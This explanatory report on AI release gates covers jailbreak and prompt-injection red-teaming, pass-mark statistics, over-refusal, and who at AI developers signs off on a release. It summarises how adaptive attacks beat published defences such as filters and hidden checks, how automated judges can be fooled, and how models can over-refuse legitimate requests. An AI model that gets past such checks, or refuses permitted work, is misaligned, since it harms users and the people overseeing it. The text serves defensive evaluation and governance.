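A fixed attack set is a list of inputs that testers prepare in advance and use on every model. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI described a test that inserted a known jailbreak into requests its model should refuse. Such tests take few resources to run and are repeatable. They are also good at catching old weaknesses that have come back, which is why OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on Astra.

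Passing a test made of jailbreaks written for other models is much less informative than failing it. Astra's card also reports results on a fixed set of difficult jailbreaks, which attacker models such as GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red teamer, wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra did well and the earlier models did worse, as OpenAI expected. OpenAI sensibly drew half the prompts from an attacker that had played no part in producing Astra's training data. But the prompts were still written to defeat other models, while real attackers would target Astra itself.

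An adaptive attacker studies the defence and revises the attack after seeing the result of each attempt. Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, measured how much difference this makes against 12 published defences for jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. The researchers attacked each defence with a method they thought likely to work against it.

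The researchers automated some attacks with a program that ran in a loop: it proposed an attack, scored how well it worked, kept the most promising versions and used them to write new ones. They also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The human attackers went through much the same loop, using their own ingenuity.

| Type of defence | How it should work | What adaptive attacks achieved |
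|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions | Remind the model of the user's task, or mark which text to trust | Above 95% against two defences, where fixed attacks had managed as little as 1% |
| Training on attacks | Teach the model to resist by showing it examples | 96% against a defence that had reported 2% |
| Filters | Use a separate program to flag suspicious text | Above 90% against three filters and 71% against a fourth |
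| Hidden checks | Run a secret test that a hijacked model should fail | 76% against one defence, and 95% once the attacker knew how it worked |

The last row is a good reason to tell the red team about the defences. The hidden check offered some protection while it stayed hidden, but its designers had published it.

On a subset of the challenges, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. But those participants were hundreds of people competing for money, and together they could put in much more effort than most red teams can. The comparison also dates from October 2025, and automated attackers have had a year to improve. People may no longer have the same lead, but a developer would need newer evidence to justify dropping them from the red team.

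The study is a limited guide to finished products. Nasr and colleagues warn that the numbers are not comparable across defences, because each was tested differently. They gave the attackers plenty of computing power, and often more feedback than an outsider would get. A company that combines several safeguards and bans suspicious accounts may be harder to attack than any of the 12 defences alone, although the study also reports that combining filters did not stop the attacks.

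The original near-zero results still do not hold. A developer that tested one of these defences only with the old attacks would have passed it, even though anyone who adapted their attack could have broken it. The pass mark for a gate should therefore apply to adaptive attacks. Developers can run the fixed set first, to avoid paying experts to attack a candidate that already fails it.

### OpenAI's robustness claim

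With enough effort, someone will probably jailbreak any current model. Nasr and colleagues deliberately disregarded the effort an attack takes, because they wanted to know whether each defence worked at all. A developer also needs to know how much effort is required, because a jailbreak that an amateur can find in an afternoon is a different problem from one that takes three specialists a month.

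OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses "robustness" for the claim that malicious users cannot access a dangerous capability. Safeguards supporting this claim can include training the model to refuse, removing dangerous material from its training data, and training it against attacks. The framework's examples of evidence are red teaming, jailbreaks seen in past deployments, and results from bounties or benchmarks, but OpenAI does not treat these as a checklist.

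For **red teaming** by experts and by automated systems, the framework notes that testers should identify "success per resources", but it gives no formula. One way to measure this is to give the same expert team 100 hours with each of two candidates. Suppose the team finds its first working jailbreak in candidate A after 2 hours and has 30 by the end, but finds only one in candidate B, after 70 hours. Reporting only that "experts jailbroke the model" would be accurate for both candidates but would omit that the team found 30 times as many jailbreaks in A in the same number of hours.

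Even this rate doesn't account for copying. Once somebody publishes a jailbreak, the next user can copy it in a minute, so the effort needed for the first success may matter more than the average. How quickly the developer can block a published jailbreak also matters. OpenAI lists the time to patch a new one as evidence for its separate claim about monitoring. It also suggests red-teaming the monitors to measure how much misuse they miss and how often they raise false alarms.

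**Jailbreaks seen in past deployments** are found through monitoring and user reports. This evidence is very valuable because the attackers were real, but it includes only the jailbreaks that somebody noticed. It also describes older models with older safeguards, so little of it applies to a new model with a new filter.

**Bounties and benchmarks** draw on outsiders' work. In a jailbreak bounty, the developer pays anyone who can break the model, which attracts people with ideas the staff didn't have. If nobody claims the money, the model may be robust or the prize may be too small. Benchmarks are easier to repeat and compare, but public ones are usually fixed sets of attacks that become less informative over time. OpenAI retired two of its own prompt-injection tests because recent models scored nearly perfectly on them.

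A developer with all three would have a much better case than one with only a benchmark score. If the three conflict, the adaptive red team's results should usually count most, because only the red team is sure to involve people deliberately attacking this release candidate.

### When the model refuses too much

A gate needs to measure usefulness as well as attack success rate, because a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. One such measure is the share of legitimate requests that the model refuses. For an agent, testers can also count how many ordinary tasks it completes with the safeguards on.

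Improving one measure often worsens the other. Many of the prompt injections that got past the filters in Nasr and colleagues' study looked like ordinary office messages, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also have flagged a lot of harmless text. Quillmere's repair has a similar drawback. Its assistant now asks the customer before writing to any new address, and a customer who sees that question twenty times a day may start to click "yes" without reading it.

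Better training can make a model both safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests, as OpenAI reports for Astra compared with its predecessors. But the balance can shift with the next version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI found the newer models less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. If the adjustment made them refuse more, as seems likely, some legitimate users were refused too, and the attack success rate alone would not show it.

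Cybersecurity makes the problem especially hard, because defenders need the same knowledge as attackers. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how Scale AI, which tests models for developers and other clients, tries to address this by having graders score the request and the answer separately.

Graders score the request from the prompt alone, before they read the reply, so that the reply doesn't affect how malicious the prompt seems. They then score how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. A user given a general explanation still has to write the code and find a target, while a user given working code only has to direct it at a target.

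The two scores together determine how serious a failure is. If a model writes a working scanner for security holes, the finding is rated medium when the user asked to check their own code and critical when the user named a target. A model can also fail by being too cautious, so the testers write prompts on the same topic in four ways and check that the model becomes more careful only as the risk rises.

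In September 2026, Scale tested six models with 1,849 human-written prompts. An AI judge recorded a violation if the reply was meant for attack rather than defence and was specific enough to act on. The worst model, which had open weights, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

This large difference would be useful to anyone choosing between the models, but it is incomplete evidence for a gate. Each prompt was a single message from a fixed set, so the rates are per attempt and nobody adapted the attack after a refusal. Oathout and colleagues themselves recommend testing a model as attackers use it, as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, and having cybersecurity experts judge what it builds. They also score a conversation as a whole, because an attacker could get a complete tool from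 a model that refuses 99% of single messages by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces.

### When the grader is wrong

An attack success rate also depends on who or what judges whether an attack succeeded. Testers often use another AI model as the judge because a test can produce far too many replies for experts to read closely. Scale's test, for example, produced about 11,000.

Nasr and colleagues warn that these judges can be attacked too. An automated attacker searches for text that the judge scores highly, and it may find text that fools the judge without getting any dangerous help from the model. The researchers therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

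Small error rates in the judge can decide whether a model is released. Quillmere's pass mark is at most 4 successful attacks in 200 tasks. Suppose a candidate has exactly 4, and the judge detects 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 2% of the other tasks. On average, the judge will report 3.6 real successes and 3.9 false ones, about 7.5 in total, so the candidate will fail when it should pass.

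The opposite error, undercounting successful attacks, is more dangerous. Suppose the attackers succeeded on 14 tasks, but the judge checks only the assistant's replies, not the emails it sent. If 10 of the 14 leaks left no sign in the replies, the judge counts only 4 and the candidate passes.

Checking the reported successes by hand removes the false alarms but doesn't find the leaks the judge missed, so someone also has to read a random sample of the supposed failures. With only 200 tasks, Quillmere's staff could check them all.

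Agents are easier to grade than chatbots in one respect, because a harmful action leaves a trace. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, the test environment automatically checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's task. Quillmere can do the same by checking outgoing mail for private data. No check that simple can determine whether a chatbot's chemistry advice would have helped someone make a weapon, so experts have to judge at least some of the answers. They will sometimes disagree, so before the attacks begin, the test plan should state whose judgment counts.

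## How is the pass mark set, and what does a pass show?

Quillmere releases its assistant if the attackers succeed on no more than 4 of 200 tasks. The company had to choose that limit, and it could have chosen a different kind of criterion. For example, it could require each new version to be no easier to hijack than the last, or ask a committee to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

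### A fixed number

A fixed numerical pass mark leaves little to argue about once the results are in, and anyone with the results can check whether a model met it. For a while, xAI published pass marks of this kind. Its December 2025 framework allowed deployment only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal set of biology and chemistry questions, which xAI had developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio (xAI, 2025). It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, which compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

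In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) drops both limits and relies on a judgement that the risks are acceptable.

The old limits had real problems. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch about an earlier xAI policy with the same limits, complained that xAI had not specified whether 1 in 20 applied with or without jailbreaks. That can decide the result. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the filter on users' requests missed 3% of restricted biology requests, but 20% once testers added text designed to get past it. For chemistry the figure rose from 0% to 12%. A 5% limit on the filter would pass it on plain requests and fail it under attack. (These are not answer rates, since the model can still refuse a request that the filter misses.)

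The choice of questions matters as much. In a post, xAI reported that a later model, Grok 4.6, refused 59.2% of red-team tasks on a biology benchmark. The tasks were different, so Grok 4.6 might still have met the old limit of 1 in 20, but that limit means little to a reader who doesn't know what the questions were.

A numerical limit also applies only to the test it was set for. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports violations on 0 to 2% of harmful chat requests, even with jailbreaks. On AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection against agents, attackers succeeded 33% of the time. The December framework set no numerical limit for prompt injection, so this result did not exceed one.

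Even a clear pass mark works only if someone enforces it. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, explaining that it was a coding model and unlikely to be widely used as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that xAI's rule had no exception for coding models.

The best way to set the pass mark is to start from how much harm the company can tolerate. Suppose strangers send Quillmere's customers 50,000 emails a year with hidden instructions, and 2% of them succeed, causing 1,000 leaks. If the company could tolerate only 50, it would need to lower the success rate to 0.1% or add another safeguard that catches 95% of the leaks.

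### No worse than the previous model

Comparing the new model with the old one avoids this calculation. The red team attacks both models in the same way, and the new one passes if it does at least as well. Nobody has to agree on an acceptable level of risk in the abstract, because customers already live with the old model's risk. The example safety framework from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the European code of practice and includes a section on "similarly safe or safer models".

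Comparing a model with its predecessor is good at catching deterioration that a fixed limit would miss. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 5% and 1% for the two modes of Grok 4.1, but 33% for the later Grok 4.20, even though plain chat refusals improved over the same period. Confirming the size of the change would require rerunning both models under identical settings, but under a rule against getting worse, xAI would at least have had to investigate.

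A pass mark based on the old model's robustness can be too low if that model was easy to attack. A successful attack can also become more dangerous as models become more capable. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but also as able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. If attacks succeed a third as often but each success does ten times the damage, the expected damage more than triples.

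Small differences are also hard to measure. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a method for retesting AI agents after changes, defines a regression as

*p*(new) < *p*(old) − *δ*

where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent behaves acceptably and *δ* is a margin. Suppose attackers succeed on 8 of 200 tasks against Quillmere's old assistant and 14 of 200 against the new one. The new one looks 3 percentage points worse, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 points better to 7.5 points worse.

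If Quillmere blocks a release only when testing proves a regression, a small test makes release more likely, because it will often miss a real regression. It would be safer to require proof that the new version is no more than *δ* worse. Even then, small losses within that margin could add up over a series of releases, so Quillmere should keep one old version as a permanent baseline.

### A judgement that the risk is acceptable

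A committee can weigh factors that a jailbreak rate doesn't measure, such as monitoring and restricted access. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't rely on either, so even a 1% jailbreak rate may be too high.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May, rules out deployment while the residual risk is unacceptable. To decide what is acceptable, OpenAI considers the probability and scale of harm, the strength of the safeguards and a set of risk tiers, and adds "appropriate safety margins". The framework gives no number for the acceptable level of risk or the margins.

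OpenAI gives one example of a margin. If it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it may treat the model as having done so. In August 2026, when preliminary tests could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI scaled up its robustness testing of the safeguards. Applying the same caution to robustness would mean treating the safeguards as inadequate until tests showed they were adequate.

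xAI's June 2026 rule is very similar, and a few of its sentences match OpenAI's word for word. xAI makes its evaluations a precondition for public release and proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable. It can also restrict features to trusted users, add controls or assess the risks again. Like OpenAI, it refers to risk tiers for each category, but OpenAI describes its tiers in detail and xAI doesn't.

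When a release decision rests on judgement, people under pressure to launch can find almost any result acceptable. Two careful committees could also reach different decisions from the same results, and an outsider would struggle to show that either had broken the rule. A company that wants to be held to its promises may not gain by replacing a poor numerical pass mark with unspecified judgement.

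A safety case can make the judgement easier to check. OpenAI describes safety cases as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, already used in other safety-critical industries. It calls them an aspiration for AI because new complexity emerges at each level of capability, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI was writing about training runs, but the format suits releases too. If Quillmere argues that leaks will be rare because customers must approve every new address, a critic can test whether customers read the requests they approve.

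A company can also combine a numerical pass mark with a judgement. This works best if a model that misses the mark cannot be released unless someone signs a waiver, and the committee can still reject a model that meets it.

### When a rival releases first

Competitors can also affect what a developer counts as acceptable. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group takes other companies' models into account when it assesses safeguards. A separate clause covers a rival that releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

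- it assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support this.

The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards protect less when the same dangerous help is available elsewhere, but still inconvenience honest users. However, the clause makes one company's pass mark depend partly on a less careful company, and it is easy to be more protective than a rival with almost no safeguards. The condition about overall risk is much stricter, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition, probably while losing customers to the rival. In judging this, it would have to consider attackers who wouldn't bother to switch products and those the rival has already banned.

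The residual risk rule of May 2026 has no such allowance for rivals. The two can still be compatible, since a rival's release may reduce how much risk OpenAI's own model adds, and OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework its foundation when it published the newer document. The rewrite OpenAI announced in August may change the clause.

### What a clean test can prove

Whichever criterion a developer uses, it has to infer from a limited number of attacks how the model will fare against others. The simplest calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and that attempts are independent, so the result of one does not change the chance of the next. The probability that *n* attempts all fail is then

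(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a red team makes 300 attempts and none succeeds, the testers can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, the probability of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, and at higher rates it would be lower. When all *n* attempts in a test fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of *p* that makes (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal 0.05, which is roughly 3/*n*.

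A limit of 0.1% needs about ten times the work:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

The red team would have to make 2,995 attempts without a success. If one attempt succeeded, it would need about 4,700 in total.

Those 300 failed attacks don't rule out a success rate just under 1%. At 1%, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Even at 0.1%, 10,000 attempts across all the product's users would produce ten successes on average.

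Results near the limit are harder to interpret. If 3 of 100 attempts succeed, the observed rate is 3%, which is below a limit of 5%. But a model with a true rate of 7.6% would still have about a 5% chance of allowing three or fewer successes, so the upper bound is 7.6%. The lower bound is about 0.8%. Because the limit lies between these bounds, the test doesn't establish whether the model meets it.

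### Deploy, block or review by hand

Bhardwaj's method has a verdict for such cases. It replaces pass and fail with pass, fail and inconclusive, based on confidence intervals, and treats a deployment gate as a statistical decision with a risk threshold that the user sets. For an attack success rate with lower bound *L*, upper bound *U* and limit *m*, the corresponding gate rule is:

- **Deploy** if *U* < *m*.
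- **Block** if *L* > *m*.
- **Manual review** if *m* lies between the bounds.

The table applies the rule to several results, with 95% confidence in each bound taken separately.

| Successful attacks | Lower bound | Upper bound | Limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 300 | 0% | 0.99% | 1% | Deploy |
| 0 of 300 | 0% | 0.99% | 0.1% | Manual review |
| 0 of 2,995 | 0% | just under 0.1% | 0.1% | Deploy |
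| 3 of 100 | 0.8% | 7.6% | 5% | Manual review |
| 10 of 100 | 5.5% | 16.4% | 5% | Block |
| 14 of 200 (Quillmere, before the repair) | 4.3% | 10.7% | 2% | Block |
| 3 of 200 (Quillmere, after the repair) | 0.4% | 3.8% | 2% | Manual review |

Quillmere released the repaired assistant under its own policy because the result of 3 in 200 was below the threshold of 4. Under the stricter rule, only a result of 0 in 200 would have shown a rate below 2%. Quillmere can reasonably keep its policy, but its managers should know that a result of 4 in 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.5%.

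If a result is inconclusive, the reviewer can ask for more attempts. For example, if 3 of the first 100 succeed and the next 53 all fail, the upper bound drops just below 5%. But the reviewer should fix the number of extra attempts beforehand, because a team that keeps testing until the bound falls below the limit is more likely to pass by chance.

Sequential tests allow for repeated looks at the data and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Bhardwaj found that one devised by the statistician Abraham Wald cut the number of runs by 78%. The experiments covered 7,605 runs with five models on ordinary work such as customer support, so they don't show how the method performs against attackers.

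Cost is a good reason to want fewer runs. Bhardwaj estimates that reliably detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario. With 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 a run, each full test would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

### Attackers who learn

All these bounds assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real attackers learn from each refusal, so the bounds understate the risk. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1% chance of success on the first attempt, 0.2% on the second, and so on up to 10% on the hundredth. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then 99.5%, compared with 9.5% if the chance stayed at 0.1%. Anyone who copies a published attack may succeed almost every time.

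The attempts in a test may not be independent either. If a red team makes ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, but success depends almost entirely on the task, the 300 attempts provide only about 30 useful observations. With no successes, the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. Sending the same prompt 300 times would provide even fewer useful observations.

The bound applies only to attacks like the ones the red team tried. A new kind of attack can have a completely different success rate, so more attempts of the same kind cannot fix an unrepresentative test. Nasr and colleagues broke defences that had passed fixed tests, and a larger fixed set would only have made the original testers more confident in the wrong success rate. The calculation is therefore more useful for rejecting a model than for approving it.

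### Choosing the best of many versions

Developers often train several versions of a model and release the one with the best results. This makes a pass easier to get by luck. Suppose Quillmere has 20 versions, each with a true attack success rate of 4%, twice what its pass mark implies. If the results are independent, each version has a 9.5% chance of passing with 4 or fewer successes in 200 tasks. The chance that at least one of the 20 passes is

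1 − (1 − 0.095)²⁰ ≈ 86%

The best version will typically show about 3 successful attacks, or 1.5%, although it is no more robust than the others. Repeating the test on one unchanged version has the same effect.

Quillmere can fix this by using one round of attacks to choose a version and a new round to decide whether to release it. Only the second result should count. If the version fails, Quillmere cannot test the runner-up with the same attacks and treat them as a new round.

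The alternative is to make each test stricter. For one version, 149 tasks without a success are enough to put the rate below 2% with 95% confidence. To keep the chance of any false pass among 20 versions below 5%, Quillmere could allow each one a 0.25% chance, which takes 297 tasks without a success. It would also have to record every version it tested, including the ones it dropped, because a reader who sees only the winner's result cannot make the correction.

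## Who signs off, and who can overrule them?

A complete gate has five roles. At Quillmere, the head of security applies the pass mark and the chief executive can waive it. Someone also runs the attacks, someone should check that the attacks were adequate, and someone should check afterward whether everyone followed the policy.

| Role | Job | At Quillmere |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Attacks the release candidate and reports the results | The red team |
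| Reviewer | Checks whether the tests are good enough to rely on | A security engineer who took no part in them |
| Recommender | Proposes go, go with conditions, hold or no-go | A committee from security, legal and customer support |
| Decider | Makes the decision and accepts the residual risk | The head of security, or the chief executive for a waiver |
| Overseer | Checks how the decider behaves and can step in | The board |

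A small company may not have enough people to separate all five roles. Some combinations cause trouble, but others are fairly harmless, such as a reviewer who also recommends, since both jobs call for scepticism about the tests.

Suppose one engineer both runs the attacks and decides on the release. The attacks succeed on 5 of 200 tasks, one more than the limit. In one of the five, the assistant reveals only a customer's first name. If the engineer decides that a first name isn't private data, the assistant passes with 4. That decision may be right, but nobody else will review it.

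A red team that reviews its own work tends to miss whatever it missed the first time. If the person who recommends a release also decides on it, the company has no record of anyone disagreeing. If the person who decides also oversees compliance with the policy, an employee who thinks that person broke it has nobody to tell.

Reporting lines can undo a formal separation between testing and the release decision. Quillmere's red team works for the head of security, who also decides whether to release. A head of security who wants to launch on time can give the red team one week instead of two, and the team may be reluctant to object because the same person sets its pay.

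### OpenAI's chain of decision

OpenAI sets out its decision roles in an appendix to the 2025 Preparedness Framework. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the staff's reports and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any residual risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

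OpenAI's advisory group cannot stop a release by objecting or by refusing to act. Leadership can reject its recommendations or decide without them, and the framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI has committed not to deploy a High-capability model without sufficient safeguards, so the gate is blocking on paper, but the chief executive has the final word on whether the safeguards are sufficient.

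The filibuster clause is useful because a slow or divided committee could delay an urgent decision to withdraw a model as easily as a launch. For emergencies, the framework also has a fast track, in which the group's chair works directly with leadership.

A bigger weakness is how much control leadership, which makes the release decision, has over the group that advises it. Leadership appoints the group's members and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. If a member kept opposing popular launches, leadership could let their term expire. Leadership also decides how much to spend on safeguards and has the final say on changes to the framework.

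OpenAI documents the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. For major deployments, OpenAI publishes the scope of the tests, the capability results and the reasoning behind the decision, possibly with redactions. The list of public disclosures doesn't include the group's recommendation, so outsiders might not learn that the chief executive had overruled the group, though employees could find out.

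OpenAI's board has the strongest power in the chain but may use it too late, because nothing in the appendix requires anyone to tell the board before a release. The board can order the company to withdraw a model that runs on OpenAI's own servers, but reversing a release achieves very little if the weights have been published.

The newer Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, keeps this chain and refers to the same appendix. It also has the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the models in Europe, oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI does not say whether these directors can stop a launch. It presents material changes in the framework to the directors and the Safety and Security Committee, and publishes the changes with reasons within 30 days.

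The committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that when OpenAI restructured, the nonprofit kept total control over only one narrow area, safety and security decisions. On this view, the nonprofit is accountable for the Hugging Face breach, including how staff supervised the models and how quickly they resumed testing. Those decisions came well before any launch, so an overseer who reviewed only releases would have missed them.

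OpenAI's rewrite of the Preparedness Framework could change any of these roles.

### Other developers

The table shows the decision roles that six other developers described in their 2025 policies: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 2.2), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 2), Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, and xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025). Companies have since revised several of these documents, so some roles may have changed.

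| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can veto | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | The board can reverse | Its reasoning, for major deployments |
| Anthropic | Staff who write the capability and safeguards reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | In effect, either of the two | Summaries of the reports |
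| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the response plan | A governance body, such as its AGI Safety Council | Nobody named separately | No set release decision; it aims to alert governments to serious unmitigated risks |
| Microsoft | Staff who make the case for deployment | Executive officers in charge of AI governance, or delegates | Nobody named separately | Evaluations and the model's risk level |
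| Meta | Research and product teams, with reviewers from several fields | A leadership team | Nobody named separately | Model cards and research papers |
| Amazon | Staff who evaluate the safeguards | Senior leadership | Nobody named separately | Information about safety evaluations |
| xAI | "Risk owners" handle particular risks | Nobody named | Nobody named | Some evaluation results, at its discretion |

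Every company that names a decider gives the decision to executives or an internal body. Anthropic's arrangement came closest to a veto because two people had to agree. If they decided to proceed, they also had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, before going ahead. That is an advantage over arrangements in which the board may hear afterwards. But the second signatory, the Responsible Scaling Officer, wasn't independent of the company. In 2024 Anthropic gave that job to Jared Kaplan, one of its co-founders.

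Phrases such as "senior leadership" also make it hard to hold anyone accountable. One named person signs NASA's memorandum, but an outsider can't tell from Amazon's or Meta's policy who signs off.

### How banks check their models

Banks have separated these roles for much longer, because they use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. In 2011 guidance, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, built the process around "effective challenge". This means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and have changes made.

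The validators, who correspond to the reviewer, should not build or use the model, or have a stake in whether it passes. Developers can do some of the testing if someone independent examines it critically. Validators also need explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate their findings. If they find significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies are fixed.

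According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. OpenAI's advisory group is probably very competent. Its influence depends on how seriously the chief executive takes it, and its incentives are mixed because its members are leaders of the company that wants to launch the model.

The comparison has limits. A bank can check a credit model against the repayment records of thousands of old loans, whereas a red team has to guess what future attackers will try. A bank also loses its own money when it relies on a bad credit model, so its executives have a selfish reason to listen to reviewers. When someone misuses a chatbot to attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on strangers. I think this is a reason for AI developers to give their reviewers more independence than banks do.

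### Waivers

A waiver makes sense only if a model can clearly fail a criterion, such as Quillmere's limit of 4 successful attacks. OpenAI's framework has no separate waiver procedure and hardly needs one, because an executive who wants to release a model can conclude that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The nearest equivalents are the written justification for accepting a risk and the public acknowledgement OpenAI promises if it relaxes safeguards after a rival's release.

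A good waiver rule specifies who may grant a waiver, how long it lasts and what must be recorded. The person who grants it should be senior to the person who applied the criterion, and preferably shouldn't earn a bonus for launching on time. Quillmere's chief executive meets the first condition but probably not the second. For a weakness that could expose customers' bank statements, Quillmere could require a board member's signature as well.

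Every waiver should also expire. Otherwise nobody has a reason to revisit the missed result, and it gradually becomes the new pass mark. Thirty days might suit Quillmere, with the board deciding on any renewal. The waiver should end early if engineers change the candidate or if somebody starts using the attack on real customers.

For the version that failed on 14 tasks, Quillmere's record might read:

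- **Missed criterion:** 14 successful attacks in 200 tasks, against a limit of 4.
- **Reason:** 50 trial customers lose their current email tool on Friday.
- **Conditions:** those 50 customers only, and no messages to new addresses.
- **Objections:** the head of the red team wanted to wait for the repair.
- **Expiry:** 30 days after signature.
- **Signed:** the chief executive and one board member.

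The objection is the entry people will most want to leave out, but the board would need it if customers' data leaked a week later.

### Would an auditor find that the gate had ever worked?

If Quillmere granted waivers for six of its last eight releases, either the pass mark would be wrong or nobody would be taking it seriously, so someone has to count the waivers. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose giving this kind of work to internal auditors, as banks and listed companies already do. The auditors work for the company or under contract to it, but report directly to the board.

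Auditors could work at three levels. They could check whether the model's filters block harmful answers under attack, whether monitoring in the surrounding systems would catch a successful jailbreak, and, at the governance level, whether the right people made the release decision with the right information. Governance audits are the cheapest, and their findings stay useful longest because committees change more slowly than models. But they can miss what engineers actually do. Equifax, the credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, yet it had left known security holes open.

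Gomez and colleagues suggest tests that an auditor could apply to a release gate:

- Find documented cases in which the safety framework stopped or materially changed a decision.
- Look for releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns or recorded dissent.
- Compare past decisions with the company's numerical limits, and identify breaches and exceptions.
- Check cryptographically that the version the company released is the version it tested.

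The first test is unusually direct, but few published system cards would let an outsider apply it. The answer also needs interpretation, because a framework may never have stopped a release for several reasons. Every model may have been safe, engineers may have fixed the problems before the gate, or executives may have ignored the framework. The auditor can distinguish these cases by looking at the release candidates that missed a criterion. If none of 12 candidates missed one, the company doesn't yet know whether its gate would stop a failing model. If 5 did and all 5 shipped unchanged, the gate didn't stop them.

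Internal auditors can also lack independence. A company might recruit them from its safety team, and they could then audit controls they had recently designed, so Gomez and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods. Even then, outsiders may see the company as auditing itself. Outsourcing the whole audit looks more independent, but the outside firm needs access to very sensitive material and may also be selling the company advice. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists.

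Timing is harder because high-risk areas usually get an audit once a year, while major AI releases come about every 110 days by the paper's figures. Three models could therefore ship between audits. Rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks, would help, but they give less assurance. The proposal draws on auditing standards and experience in other industries, so its costs and benefits at an AI developer are still largely guesswork.

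### Independence at OpenAI in 2026

Three events at OpenAI in 2026 tested how independent its testers and reviewers were.

In August the *Financial Times* reported that, at the end of July, OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The newspaper did not withdraw its report. Both sides agree that different senior staff now handle different subjects, so the dispute is mostly about whether they still form a team.

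The formal decision roles did not change either way. The risk is that nobody below the advisory group puts the evidence together. According to OpenAI's framework, a model with strong cyber abilities might get around the monitoring the company uses to control other risks, so a biology specialist needs to know what the cybersecurity specialist has found. Jain may well make sure of that, since they all report to the same person.

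The second event is harder to assess. On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

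The researchers give a different account. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes the company fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

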